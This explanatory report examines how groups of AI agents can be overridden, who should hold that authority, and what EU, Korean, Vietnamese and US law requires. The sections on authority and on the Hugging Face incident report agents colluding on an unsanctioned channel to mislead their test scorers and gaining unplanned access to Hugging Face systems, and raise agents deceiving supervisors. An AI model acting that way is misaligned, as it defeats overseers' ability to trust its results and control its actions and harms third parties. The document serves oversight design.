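# Overriding AI agents that work in groups: who decides, how collective risk is measured, and how overrides are reviewed

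## What does it mean to override an AI agent, and why do groups make it harder?

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that chooses and carries out a series of actions to complete a task, using tools such as email, databases and payment systems. It can book a flight, file a form or pay a bill, while a chatbot only answers questions. Overriding an agent means stepping in to replace, block, pause or end its action. Companies and laboratories now run agents in groups, sometimes hundreds at a time, so the people responsible must decide who may step in, on what grounds, and whether to act on one agent or all of them.

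A small commercial case illustrates why someone might need to override an AI agent. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how the AI company Anthropic let its model Claude run an office vending machine for a month. Claude found suppliers and adjusted the stock sensibly, but it also sold novelty metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts to employees who asked, and finished the month at a loss. In a later round, Anthropic used improved models and added a second AI agent as "CEO" to supervise the first. Results in Anthropic's own offices improved substantially, although the better models may have contributed as much as the CEO agent. The same system did worse in the offices of the Wall Street Journal, where it lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish.

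An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. The term comes from principal-agent theory in economics, which studies how people keep control over delegates who know more about the job than they do. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) keep this vocabulary but drop the assumption that an agent, like a human delegate, has its own interests that the principal can steer with pay and penalties. An AI agent is more likely to go wrong because it has acquired dispositions that diverge from what the principal wants, or because its behaviour drifts over time. Pay and penalties do little to correct either problem, so more of the control has to come from outside the agent.

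The supervising layer exercises that outside control. It consists of the people, software or other AI systems with the power to change what the agents do. The layer does not normally change an agent's policy, which in AI research means the way an agent chooses its next action from what it has seen. Retraining an agent or giving it new instructions changes its policy, but an override changes only what happens to a particular choice, so the agent may well propose the same thing again a minute later.

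The running example is an invented company with 100 purchasing agents, all running on the same underlying model. Each agent can pay suppliers up to $10,000, so together they can spend up to $1 million. The company is the principal. Its supervising layer is a program that checks every proposed payment, a second AI system that looks for odd spending patterns, and an on-call purchasing manager.

### Kinds of override

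Overrides range from a brief question to a full shutdown and reversal. The table lists them roughly in order of force.

| Override | Effect | In the purchasing company |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for approval | The action waits until a person decides | An agent wants to pay $8,000 to a supplier the company has never used, and the payment waits for the manager's answer |
| Block one action | The action does not happen | An agent tries to pay an invoice that another agent paid yesterday, and the checking program refuses the payment |
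| Substitute a safe action | A different action happens instead | A payment request carries an unfamiliar bank account number, and the program puts in the account on file |
| Pause | The agent does nothing more until someone resumes it | An agent has ordered the same part six times in an hour, and the manager freezes it with its work intact |
| Withdraw permissions | The agent keeps working with fewer tools | The manager removes an agent's access to payments, but it can still compare prices and draft orders |
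| Stop | The agent's run ends for good | The manager shuts the agent down and gives its open orders to a colleague |
| Undo | Someone reverses what has already happened | The company cancels the orders and asks its bank to recall the payments |

The ranking is approximate, since an hour's pause may hamper an agent more than losing one minor permission. Undoing comes last because it applies to actions the agent has already taken, though it is not always the harshest measure. The same word can also refer to quite different mechanisms in different systems.

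Approval is the most familiar kind of override. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of research and commercial products, found that products differ widely in how often they ask for it. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asks the user before every action by default, but it also has an "always allow" option that lets the user approve many later actions in advance. Other products let the agent work freely inside a sealed-off environment and interrupt the user only when an action would cross its boundary. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, lets the user approve, edit or reject an action, so the user can replace what the agent proposed with something else.

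The consequences of blocking an agent's action depend on the system's design. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) sets out a scheme in which agents submit each proposed step to a checking engine before they take it. If the engine blocks the step, the whole task fails and the incident goes to a higher authority. This makes a block closer to a stop, since a purchasing agent that was refused one payment would not move on to the next invoice.

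Substituting one action for another can hide the override from later reviewers. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes a "modify" operation in which the supervising software rewrites a proposed action and returns it to the agent as though it were the original. In the paper's example, an agent is about to pass a sensitive identifier to a tool, and the software replaces the identifier with a coded reference. The agent then reasons from the altered version. This keeps the work moving, but the agent's own account of its actions will not show that anyone intervened. Unless the supervising software keeps a separate record, a later reader could mistake the substituted action for the agent's own choice.

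Withdrawing permissions matters because an agent is more than a model. As Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* explains, an agent consists of a model and a harness, the software that connects the model to files, accounts and tools and so determines what it can actually do. Telling the model to stop achieves little if the harness still gives it access to those tools. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (2026) proposes a design that removes the dependence on the model's cooperation. The agent never holds the credentials for consequential actions. A separate connector holds them, and it must obtain a current authorisation from the supervising software each time, which can allow the action, hold it, escalate it to a person or deny it. In the purchasing company, the manager would then not need an agent's agreement to cut off its payments. (Whether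 the cut takes effect before the money moves is another matter.)

The same design requires an engineer, not the agent, to keep a list of actions and record whether the company can reverse each one and whether it binds anyone outside the company. This matters for the last row of the table, because a draft order inside the company's system is easy to delete, but a payment that has reached a dishonest supplier may be gone. A supervisor cannot count on undoing the damage from such actions, so a useful override has to come before the action.

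### Approving and watching

The table doesn't specify what the human supervisor does for most of the day. In a human-in-the-loop arrangement, a person must approve an action before the agent takes it. In a human-on-the-loop arrangement, the agent acts on its own while a person watches and can intervene. If the purchasing manager goes to lunch, the company stops buying under human-in-the-loop but continues buying unsupervised under human-on-the-loop.

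*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), by Kevin Feng and colleagues, defines five levels of autonomy by the user's role, from operator at the lowest level to approver and observer at the two highest. When the user is an approver, the agent asks for help if it fails, reaches a high-risk state or needs a permission, rather than before every action. The user can also set conditions for asking in advance. An observer can only read activity logs and use an emergency off switch.

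Other works that use the scale change these definitions slightly, in ways that matter for overrides. In *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, the approver is needed only when the agent meets an obstacle it cannot resolve alone. This leaves much of the decision about when to involve a human to the agent, and an agent that wrongly believes a payment is routine will not ask about it. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's agents by risk, does not mention the off switch and describes the observer as someone who can only monitor, which taken literally means the observer cannot override anything.

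The idea of overriding a machine is much older than AI agents. In the 1970s Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at MIT, studied how people could control machines in hard-to-reach places such as the sea floor. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed how the human operator's task changes with the degree of automation and introduced a ten-level scale of automation that later scales built on. Sheridan used the term "supervisory control" for the middle ground between manual control and full automation, where the machine runs by itself for short periods under restricted conditions while a person monitors it and occasionally takes over or gives it new instructions.

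In *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Robotics*, a later chapter on robots in space, Sheridan compared this kind of supervision to directing and monitoring a human subordinate, and noted that a single command station could supervise many robots. He also reported that simple tracking experiments suggested one person finds it very difficult to control several independent tasks at once. Closely linked movements that served one task were relatively manageable if the operator had suitable controls. A hundred agents buying different goods from different suppliers look more like the difficult case, although watching software is not the same as steering a mechanical arm.

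Sheridan divided the supervisor's work into five functions: planning the task, teaching it to the machine, monitoring the machine, intervening when necessary, and learning from the result. Monitoring is the hardest to keep up, because attention drifts and anomalies come to look normal. Baum and colleagues apply these functions to AI agents and argue that agents make the monitoring problem worse in principle, not just in degree. Their example is an agent that handles dozens of items of a researcher's correspondence an hour. She gains little by delegating if she reviews each item, but if she looks only at overall patterns, she may recognise a harmful one after the damage is done.

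Approving every payment individually quickly becomes impractical in a group. If 100 purchasing agents each propose 20 payments a day, the manager faces 2,000 requests, which would take more than 33 hours to review at one minute each. The quality of the approvals would probably fall. Feng and colleagues list the prevention of "meaningless approvals" among the open questions for their approver level.

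Baum and colleagues propose moving part of the supervision to the period before the agent acts. The principal writes down rules, limits and the conditions under which the agent must hand over to a person, then inspects the results and revises the rules for the next round. People can still intervene in real time, but on terms fixed in advance. This seems right for a single agent whose principal knows roughly what could go wrong. It works less well for a group, because the principal has to anticipate combinations of actions as well as individual mistakes.

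### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, during OpenAI's internal tests of its models' cybersecurity skills, a large number of agents gained unplanned access to systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, is the fullest independent account. METR sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to OpenAI's premises.

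OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but METR found that roughly 1,200 of them communicated on an unsanctioned message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 later took part in the attack, which grew out of joint efforts to mislead the software that scored the tests. In those efforts, the agents reached milestones that none could have reached alone, often because some agents put their own tasks at risk by running experiments to produce information for the others.

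This last finding matters most for supervision. A reviewer who judges each agent by its own task could see only a failed experiment and miss its value, which lay in how hundreds of other agents used the result. Testing agents one at a time has the same limitation, because an agent tested alone has no other agents to cooperate with.

Some supervising software already monitors agents as a group. The engine in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* observes all the agents in an organisation, partly so that it can enforce barriers to the flow of information between them. This improves on separate checks, but the engine can evaluate only the steps that reach it. It might have missed what the agents at OpenAI were doing, because they were using a channel that was not supposed to exist.

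The evidence from this incident is limited. METR's team had only six days on site, and the volume of material forced them to delegate much of their analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, though METR states that, except where its report notes otherwise, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. The setting was unusual too. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models were operating under reduced safeguards, and the main driver was a research model that the company used only internally. The incident therefore shows that agents can combine in ways their supervisors did not intend, but it gives no estimate of how often ordinary business agents would do so.

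### Authority, measurement and review

Staff at OpenAI had an early opportunity to intervene. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports, from OpenAI's own technical account, that a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27. Staff traced the activity to agents that were messaging one another, and those on call decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. The decision looks poor in hindsight, though it may have been reasonable given what they knew. It raises the question of whether such decisions should be left to the person on duty, a separate safety team, or software that halts the run until someone senior restarts it. The purchasing manager is in a similar position. Freezing one agent delays a delivery, while freezing all 100 may halt the company's buying, and it is not obvious that the same person should be able to do both.

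Whoever has the authority to override the agents needs a way to measure the risk they pose as a group. Suppose 40 of the company's 100 purchasing agents each pay a $9,000 deposit to the same cheap supplier. Each payment is below the $10,000 limit and passes its individual check, but the company now has $360,000 with one firm that might go bankrupt. The company cannot find its total risk by assessing one agent and multiplying by 100, because agents that share a model may share its faults and one agent's actions can change what another does.

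Overrides are also hard to review, because when one works, the harm does not happen and nobody can observe directly whether the override was necessary. If the manager freezes all 100 agents for a day, everyone will see the missed orders by the evening, but the loss that the freeze may have prevented will not appear in the accounts. A manager judged only on visible losses would learn to intervene too little. A reviewer would need to know what the agents had proposed, which rule led to the freeze and who ordered it to judge the decision fairly, and would have to be able to read all of that at the scale on which the agents work.

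## Who should have the authority to override an agent?

The purchasing company could give the power to stop its agents to the on-call manager, its checking software, several parties at once, or the agents themselves. Outsiders may also have a claim to that power. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* raises the case of agents built into business software, where either the vendor or the customer's chief information officer might expect to be the one who stops them.

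The authority to override an agent would ideally go to a party that acts quickly, understands the situation, gains nothing from letting the agent keep running, and can be held accountable afterwards. No candidate does well on all four criteria. A company can also divide the authority, giving different parties the jobs of stopping an agent, restarting it and setting its limits.

### A person decides every consequential override

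The case for a human decision-maker is mainly about knowledge and accountability. The manager may know things that aren't in the agents' records, such as that a supplier's factory flooded last week or that an odd-looking order began with a spoken request from the finance director. She can also explain her decision, and the company can retrain or discipline her if she was careless.

It is hard to decide which overrides are consequential. If most payments qualify, the manager is back to reviewing 2,000 requests a day. In the companion report on agents to the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) cite submissions by the AI companies Perplexity and Anthropic to a US government consultation. Both submissions describe "approval fatigue", in which users who see too many prompts start approving them without looking. The report also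 cites work at Google DeepMind that anticipates attackers who cause this fatigue deliberately or give the reviewer harmless-looking summaries. Giving one person sole authority over the agents can therefore expose that person to attack as well as delay decisions.

Defenders of human authority can reply that a person need not hold the same power over every action. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, designed a supervising layer for robots that offers five "authority modes":

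- **Approval-required:** a person must confirm an action before it happens.
- **Approval-on-escalation:** a person must confirm only in high-risk situations.
- **Interrupt-enabled:** a person can pause or stop the agent at any time.
- **Takeover-enabled:** a person can assume direct control.
- **Review-only:** a person inspects what happened afterwards.

The modes differ most when the person does nothing. Under approval-required, the agent waits. Under approval-on-escalation, the agent waits only before risky actions. The software usually decides which actions are risky, so it holds part of the authority. Under interrupt-enabled and takeover-enabled, the agent continues. Review-only gives the person no power over the action being reviewed, although she may change the rules for the next one.

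The purchasing company could require approval for payments to new suppliers and rely on interruption for the rest. Takeover suits the company less well because, although an operator can steer one robot arm, the manager could not take over 100 negotiations at once. Qin and colleagues limit their design to a single agent.

None of the modes removes the manager's conflict of interest. If her employer judges her on whether parts arrive on time, she has a reason to leave an agent running even when she doubts it. The on-call staff who let OpenAI's evaluation continue in June 2026 worked for the company that wanted its results. This may not have influenced them, but the same decision would have been easier to trust if an outsider had made it. The purchasing company could give the power to override to someone in another department, who would be more independent but would know less about the suppliers.

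### Software decides within limits that people set

Software is fast and consistent. It can refuse a payment at any hour, before any money moves, and it applies the same limit to every request.

Qin and colleagues formalize this argument. In their design, the robot's hardware accepts commands only from the supervising layer. That layer first checks whether the robot may use the requested capability at all, then whether this particular use meets the rules. It can allow, modify, deny or escalate the request. Because the hardware has no other source of commands, they can prove that no action reaches it without passing both checks.

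The proof assumes that no other route exists, which the designer has to establish separately. It also shows only that the layer checks every request, and those checks may still be wrong. In simulated trials the layer intercepted 96.2% of unauthorised actions before they began, but it detected only 61.3% of the violations that arose while an action was under way. The second figure mostly reflects the sensitivities the researchers gave their simulated detectors (30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, which average 60%), so it is little evidence of how well real monitors would perform.

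The main objection is that someone still has to oversee the overseer. Bengio and colleagues report that leading developers increasingly use AI to supervise AI internally, including in safety evaluations, and that human operators may struggle to understand and verify this supervision. If the purchasing company's second AI system runs on the same model as its agents, it may misread the same forged invoice. A vendor that supplies both the agents and the monitor also has a commercial reason to make the alarms less sensitive.

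The reply is that people keep the authority that matters, because they set the limits and remain answerable for them. Under what Baum and colleagues call "strict moral answerability", the principal owes an explanation for harm even if she was not at fault, because she could have taken precautions earlier. They distinguish four kinds of failure and place responsibility differently for each. In the purchasing company, nobody may have thought to limit deposits to a single supplier (specification), an engineer may have typed $100,000 instead of $10,000 (translation), an agent may have broken a sound rule (compliance), or the manager may have left the logs unread for a month (inspection).

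Letting software override an agent works well when the software applies a written rule. It works less well when a supervising AI stops an agent because its spending "looks odd", since nobody made that decision in advance. A sensible compromise is to let software take only the steps that people can easily reverse. Bengio and colleagues describe a "containment ladder" from IBM, which starts with slowing an agent's use of tools and ends with a kill switch that permits no recovery. IBM's ladder matches the response to the severity of the problem, but a company could also use it to divide authority, letting software take the milder steps and leaving the most severe to a person.

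### Several parties can stop an agent but must agree to restart it

Under this arrangement, the manager, the finance department, the security team, the checking program and the AI monitor could each pause an agent, but none could restart it alone. The argument for this is that an unnecessary pause delays an order by an hour, while a missed fraud may permanently cost $10,000. The arrangement also limits conflicts of interest, since a manager worried about deliveries cannot overrule a pause by finance.

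The obvious objection is that letting more people stop an agent leads to more false stops, and one nervous or malicious supervisor could halt the business. Requiring several votes would reduce that danger, but it has a drawback that simple arithmetic can show.

Suppose five supervisors each raise a false alarm on 2% of harmless payments and miss 10% of harmful ones, and their errors are independent. If any one of them can stop a payment, a harmless payment goes through only when none of them raises an alarm, so the chance of a false stop is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%. A harmful payment goes through only if all five miss it, and the chance of that is 0.1⁵, or 0.001%.

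If three must agree, a false stop needs at least three false alarms on the same payment:

10 × 0.02³ × 0.98² + 5 × 0.02⁴ × 0.98 + 0.02⁵ ≈ 0.008%

The multipliers 10 and 5 count the ways in which exactly three or four of the five supervisors could be wrong. A harmful payment now gets through when at least three miss it:

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.9%

If one vote were enough to stop a payment, the company would wrongly stop about 192 of its 2,000 harmless payments a day. Requiring three votes would reduce that to about one a week, but it would let through more than 800 times as many harmful payments.

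Both results depend heavily on the supervisors' errors being independent. Suppose instead that 2% of harmful payments fool all five supervisors, perhaps because the forgery is very good, and that 0.5% of harmless payments alarm all five. Each supervisor's error rates stay at 10% and 2%, and the remaining errors are independent.

| Votes needed to stop | False stops, independent errors | Misses, independent errors | False stops, some shared errors | Misses, some shared errors |
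|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 9.6% | 0.001% | 7.8% | 2.0% |
| Two | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.7% | 2.0% |
| Three | 0.008% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 2.5% |

When supervisors share errors, the one-vote rule goes from almost no misses to missing 2% of harmful payments, though its false stops fall slightly because more of the false alarms occur on the same payments. The three-vote rule had almost no false stops, and now it has about 65 times as many. Adding more supervisors with the same blind spot would never bring the misses below 2%, so a company gains more from supervisors who fail in different ways than from more supervisors who fail in the same way. These percentages are invented, and a real company would find shared errors hard to estimate because it would see few of them.

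The restart rule needs similar care. Suppose one vote can pause a payment and three can release it. If three supervisors miss a fraud and two catch it, the two will pause the payment and the three will then release it. If nobody changes their mind, 0.9% of harmful payments still get through, the same as if the company had required three votes to stop them. The pause helps only if the supervisors use it to learn more, for instance by phoning the supplier. A good restart rule would therefore require new evidence as well as votes. It would also name a senior person who decides when the group cannot agree by a deadline, which prevents deadlock and leaves someone answerable for the outcome.

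### Agents check one another

An agent checking other agents works at their speed, and the number of potential checkers grows with the group. Agents may also have useful local knowledge. For example, an agent negotiating with a supplier could notice that 39 others are about to pay the same firm a deposit. Bengio and colleagues describe an IBM framework in which auxiliary agents run alongside the main one, so that people do not have to rely on what the main agent reports about itself.

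However, agents built on the same model are likely to share its errors, which is the worst case in the voting arithmetic. Agents that work together to mislead their scorers, as those in the Hugging Face incident did, would also be poor judges of one another. And if agents can stop their peers, an attacker who took over one agent could use that power to stop the honest ones.

A company can reduce these problems by using a different model for the checking agents, and by letting them raise an alarm or impose a short pause but never clear or restart another agent. This seems to be the right use for them, but it gives up most of the case for agent authority, since the agents then provide information while the authority stays elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues also recommend that no agent should be able to tamper with the mechanisms for stopping it, and a group of agents that controlled one another's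 off switches would come close to breaking that principle. Accountability is also weakest under this arrangement, because the only people the company could question after a bad decision would be those who set it up.

### Two authorities in conflict: the Überlingen collision

When more than one party can override, their orders may conflict. Aviation has a well-documented case. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft and a Tupolev 154 passenger jet were flying at about 36,000 feet on crossing paths near Überlingen in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich was responsible for both. Each aircraft also carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that detects nearby aircraft and tells the pilots to climb or descend. When two aircraft carry it, their systems coordinate so that one aircraft climbs and the other descends.

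BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the official German account, reconstructs the last minute. The controller noticed the conflict late. At 21:34:49, 43 seconds before the collision, he told the Tupolev's crew to descend quickly to 35,000 feet, and the pilot in command ordered the descent while the controller was still speaking. Seven seconds after the controller began his instruction, TCAS ordered the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend.

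The Boeing's pilot followed TCAS. In the Tupolev, a copilot pointed out the TCAS instruction to climb. The pilot in command answered that the controller was guiding them down, and the crew continued to descend. The controller then repeated his instruction and told them the other aircraft was to their right, when it was on their left. The two aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, both still descending, and all 71 people on board died.

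If both crews had obeyed TCAS, one aircraft would have climbed and the other descended. If the Boeing had stayed level, the Tupolev's descent would have taken it away from the Boeing's altitude. The danger arose because one crew obeyed TCAS while the other obeyed the controller. Each crew's safe choice depended on what the other would do, so neither could solve the problem by picking whichever order seemed better at the time. Both needed to know beforehand which order took priority.

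The rules in 2002 did not settle whether pilots should follow air traffic control or TCAS. The Tupolev's operations manual gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions, but ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, had circulated training guidance in 1997 instructing pilots to follow TCAS if the two conflicted. BFU found the international, national and company rules incomplete and partly contradictory. A nearly identical conflict over Japan in January 2001 had already given warning of the problem. Albright (2012), in *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, recounts how two airliners carrying 677 people narrowly missed each other because the pilots saw the danger in time. At Überlingen, darkness and the closing speed made it impossible for the pilots to do the same.

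UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)* now requires pilots to follow a TCAS order to climb or descend, even against a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Once the crew reports the order, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the crew reports that it is clear of the conflict. The controller resumes responsibility for keeping the aircraft apart only after acknowledging a report that the crew is returning to the earlier clearance. TCAS therefore takes authority immediately, but returning it requires an exchange between the crew and the controller, much like the stop and restart rules above.

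TCAS takes priority over the controller only on one narrow question, where it has better information, so this is not a general rule that machines outrank people. Eurocontrol's *ACAS Bulletin 22* explains that the pilot must follow the controller's instructions until TCAS orders a manoeuvre, and that a warning of nearby traffic does not change this. ICAO also ranks stall, windshear and ground-proximity warnings above TCAS. FlightGlobal reports that TCAS is trusted over the controller because its data are more accurate and arrive faster than the controller's radar picture, particularly when an aircraft is climbing or descending quickly.

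Pilots may disobey the higher authority even when the order of precedence is clear. Learmount describes a later near miss in which a Boeing 767 pilot ignored a TCAS order to descend and followed the controller's instruction to climb, and the two aircraft passed 400 feet apart vertically. Precedence also does little good if the overruled authority does not know it has been overruled. At Überlingen the Boeing's crew reported their TCAS descent by radio, but the controller did not take in the message. BFU recommended that aircraft send TCAS orders to controllers automatically. Another controller, in Karlsruhe, received an alert about the conflict more than two minutes before the collision and tried to telephone Zurich, but could not get through.

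The purchasing company faces a slower version of the same problem. Suppose the checking program blocks a deposit while the manager tells the agent to pay before an offer expires. The company should have decided beforehand which order takes priority, when that priority begins and ends, and how the overruled party finds out. It might rank the program's written limits above the manager's order, but let the manager overrule the AI monitor's judgement that a payment is safe. If she thinks a limit is wrong, she can ask the company to change it, but she should not be able to waive it during a dispute.

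The Tupolev's crew had to choose a direction because an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, but an agent can usually pause. The company can therefore set a simple default that when two instructions conflict, the agent follows the more cautious one. Even this can go wrong if the agent pauses after cancelling an old order for a vital part and before placing the new one.

TCAS also measures the position and movement of other aircraft and coordinates with their systems. A payment monitor has no comparable measure of a harmful purchase, and it may have no connection to the supplier's supervising software. An AI monitor should have priority over people only on particular matters that it has been shown to judge better than they do. Finally, unlike an aircraft, an agent might try to deceive its supervisors, and knowing which one has priority would help it choose which one to mislead.

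### Keeping oversight across a chain of agents

An order of precedence has limited use if it covers only part of the work. Suppose a purchasing agent asks a shipping company's agent to arrange freight, and the shipping agent passes the bookings to several agents of its own. The purchasing agent's manager may stop it and find an hour later that the bookings have continued.

In their principle on human oversight, Bengio and colleagues recommend that whoever operates the orchestration layer maintain coherent oversight across the chain when agents work across organisations or delegate to other agents. The orchestration layer is the software that assigns tasks to agents and passes work between them. Its operator can see which agent delegated what, and can send a stop order to all of them faster than a manager could telephone each company. The operator is also well placed to notice contradictions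 between organisations' rules, like the one BFU found after Überlingen.

The operator is a weaker choice for other reasons too. It may be a vendor that is paid for each completed task and so loses money whenever someone stops an agent, and it may not know why a particular purchase matters. It also may not control everything the agents interact with. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that no single party controls the whole system, and they assign responsibility for reversing an agent's effects to whoever controls the environment it runs in, which could be the company using the agent, the platform provider or both. Their principle is a recommendation, separate from any legal duties, and is drawn partly from AI developers' own practices. They describe managing multi-agent systems as an area of continuing research.

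The principle is easier to defend if it gives the operator a duty to pass on stop orders rather than an exclusive right to give them. The operator would make sure that a stop order from any authorised party reached every agent further down the chain, and that none of them restarted before the required people had agreed. In the purchasing company, the checking program could block payments that broke written limits, and the manager, finance and security could each pause an agent. The AI monitor and the other agents could raise alarms. A restart would need new evidence and the agreement of both the manager and someone outside the purchasing department. The shipping company would have to accept these terms in its contract, because otherwise the purchasing company could withdraw its own agent's permissions but not stop the shipping company's agents.

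## What do current laws say about who must be able to stop an agent?

The purchasing company could use a contract to require its shipper to stop the shipper's agents on request. Without one, it would depend on what the law says about three separate matters: who must build and maintain a way to stop an agent, who may order someone to use it, and who bears the loss if the stop was a mistake. A law can cover only one of these. For example, it could require every shipping agent to have a stop function without giving the shipper's customers a right to have it used.

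*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found a binding stop requirement of any kind in only seven. Some of the seven apply only to a service or its use. For example, a Chinese regulator can order a provider to suspend a chatbot service. Three provide for stopping a running system: the EU AI Act, an older Korean statute and Vietnam's new AI law. The safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI allow for delaying or withholding a model in some circumstances, but none provides for halting one that is already running.

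### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a "high-risk" AI system while it is in use. They must be able to disregard, override or reverse a particular output, and to interrupt the whole system through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The duty falls mainly on the provider, the company that develops the system or puts its own name on it. The provider must supply a system that people can oversee and stop. The deployer, the company that uses the system, must then assign people to do so. A company that builds agents for its own use can be both.

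Article 14 probably would not apply to the purchasing company. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that most AI agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, is such a product itself, or is intended for use in one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice. Buying parts from suppliers is not a listed use, but screening job applicants is, because employment is one of the eight areas.

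Most high-risk duties, including those in Article 14, were due to apply from August 2026, but that summer the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until then, companies that fall under Article 14 can use it as a design guide, but nobody can enforce it.

### Agents from several suppliers

Article 14 refers to "the high-risk AI system" in the singular. Suppose the purchasing company uses three agents from different suppliers to hire staff. One reads applications, another interviews candidates, and the third ranks them. The Act could apply to these agents in two ways.

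If one firm combined the agents into a single product, the group could count as one system. The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs, and it doesn't limit how many agents a system can contain. The firm would then be the product's provider and would need a way to stop all three agents.

If each agent counts as a separate system, each supplier could comply by fitting its own stop button, and nobody would have to make the buttons work together. The company might halt the interviews while the ranking continued. Treating the group as one system seems the better reading for a package that one firm sells. That reading is much harder to apply to agents that meet only while working, such as a buyer's agent and a shipper's agent, because no firm put that group on the market.

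Even a firm that is clearly the provider may not control everything needed to stop an agent. Perez lists six places where someone could halt an agent: the model, its connections to tools, the server running the agent's program, the servers running the model, the chips, and the power supply. Different firms often control them. If the developer stops the model from producing output, the agent's program may still carry out instructions it has already received. If the deployer shuts down the program's server, someone can start the program again elsewhere.

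The Act does require the provider of a high-risk system and its component suppliers to agree in writing on the technical access and help that the provider needs to comply. Perez points out that this provision doesn't cover what they owe one another when someone has to stop the system. A firm that substantially modifies a high-risk system can also become its legal provider while another company still operates the underlying model, so the duty may pass to the firm less able to carry it out. Gardhouse and colleagues trace such difficulties to the Act's assumptions that an AI system has clear boundaries and that responsibility divides neatly between known roles.

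The Act also does not define "safe state". Whether one agent has stopped safely may depend on what the others do next. For instance, if the interviewing agent halts before passing on its notes, the ranking agent might treat the missing interviews as failures.

Perez proposes that the law require, before anyone deploys a system, a plan for stopping it that binds every party whose cooperation the stop would need. The purchasing company would then have a legal right to roughly what it otherwise has to negotiate with its shipper. For low-value work, the paperwork could cost more than the risk justifies, so the requirement would need a threshold below which it doesn't apply.

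### An existing group-level duty in financial trading

EU financial law already requires some firms to be able to stop a whole group of automated actors. Under Article 12 of Delegated Regulation 2017/589, investment firms that trade by algorithm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders at any or all of the trading venues they are connected to. The regulation calls this "kill functionality". It covers orders from individual traders, trading desks and clients, so a firm could not comply by giving each algorithm its own off switch if it might not reach them all in time.

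The firm must also be able to tell which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order. This lets it cancel one algorithm's orders and leave the rest in place. The regulation also requires compliance staff to have access to the kill function or to be in contact at all times with someone who has it, so the traders who profit from an algorithm are not the only people able to stop its orders.

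A similar rule would suit the purchasing company. If 40 agents were about to pay deposits to the same doubtful supplier, the company could cancel every unsent payment without first working out which agent had made the mistake. It would need a central record of its agents' open orders, which it should have anyway.

The analogy has limits, though. Kill functionality cancels orders waiting to trade but does not reverse completed trades. Trading venues accept cancellations in standard electronic formats, while an agent's unfinished business may include emails, verbal promises and bookings that no single command can withdraw. The duty also covers only a firm's own orders, and halting trading across a whole market is a separate power.

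### Who may order a stop?

The AI Act spreads the power to halt a high-risk system among four parties:

| Party | Power or duty |
|---|---|
| The person whom the deployer assigns to oversee the system | May override its output or press stop |
| The deployer | Must suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk, and must inform the authorities and the provider or distributor |
| The provider | Must correct, disable, withdraw or recall a system that does not comply with the Act |
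| The national market surveillance authority | May require the operator to correct, withdraw or recall a risky system, with at most 15 working days to do it |

Only the last of these is a public body, and it has no power over the stop button. Perez also objects that the deployer judges whether it has reason to suspend, using instructions written by the provider. An authority that can give an operator up to 15 working days is clearly not meant for a group of agents that could spend $1 million in an afternoon.

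Korea and Vietnam give the state a more direct role. In Korea, the head of any central government agency can ask a developer, provider or user to activate an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life or body, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. Perez doubts that this power would work in an emergency, because so many agencies hold it and no dedicated body coordinates them. In Vietnam, the authorities can require a temporary suspension after a serious incident.

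No American AI law gives officials a comparable power over a running system. In June 2026 the US government used export controls instead, ordering Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. Congress, would require some AI companies to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off users, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. It would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from an AI system they offer to others, if developing the system took more than $100 million of computing power.

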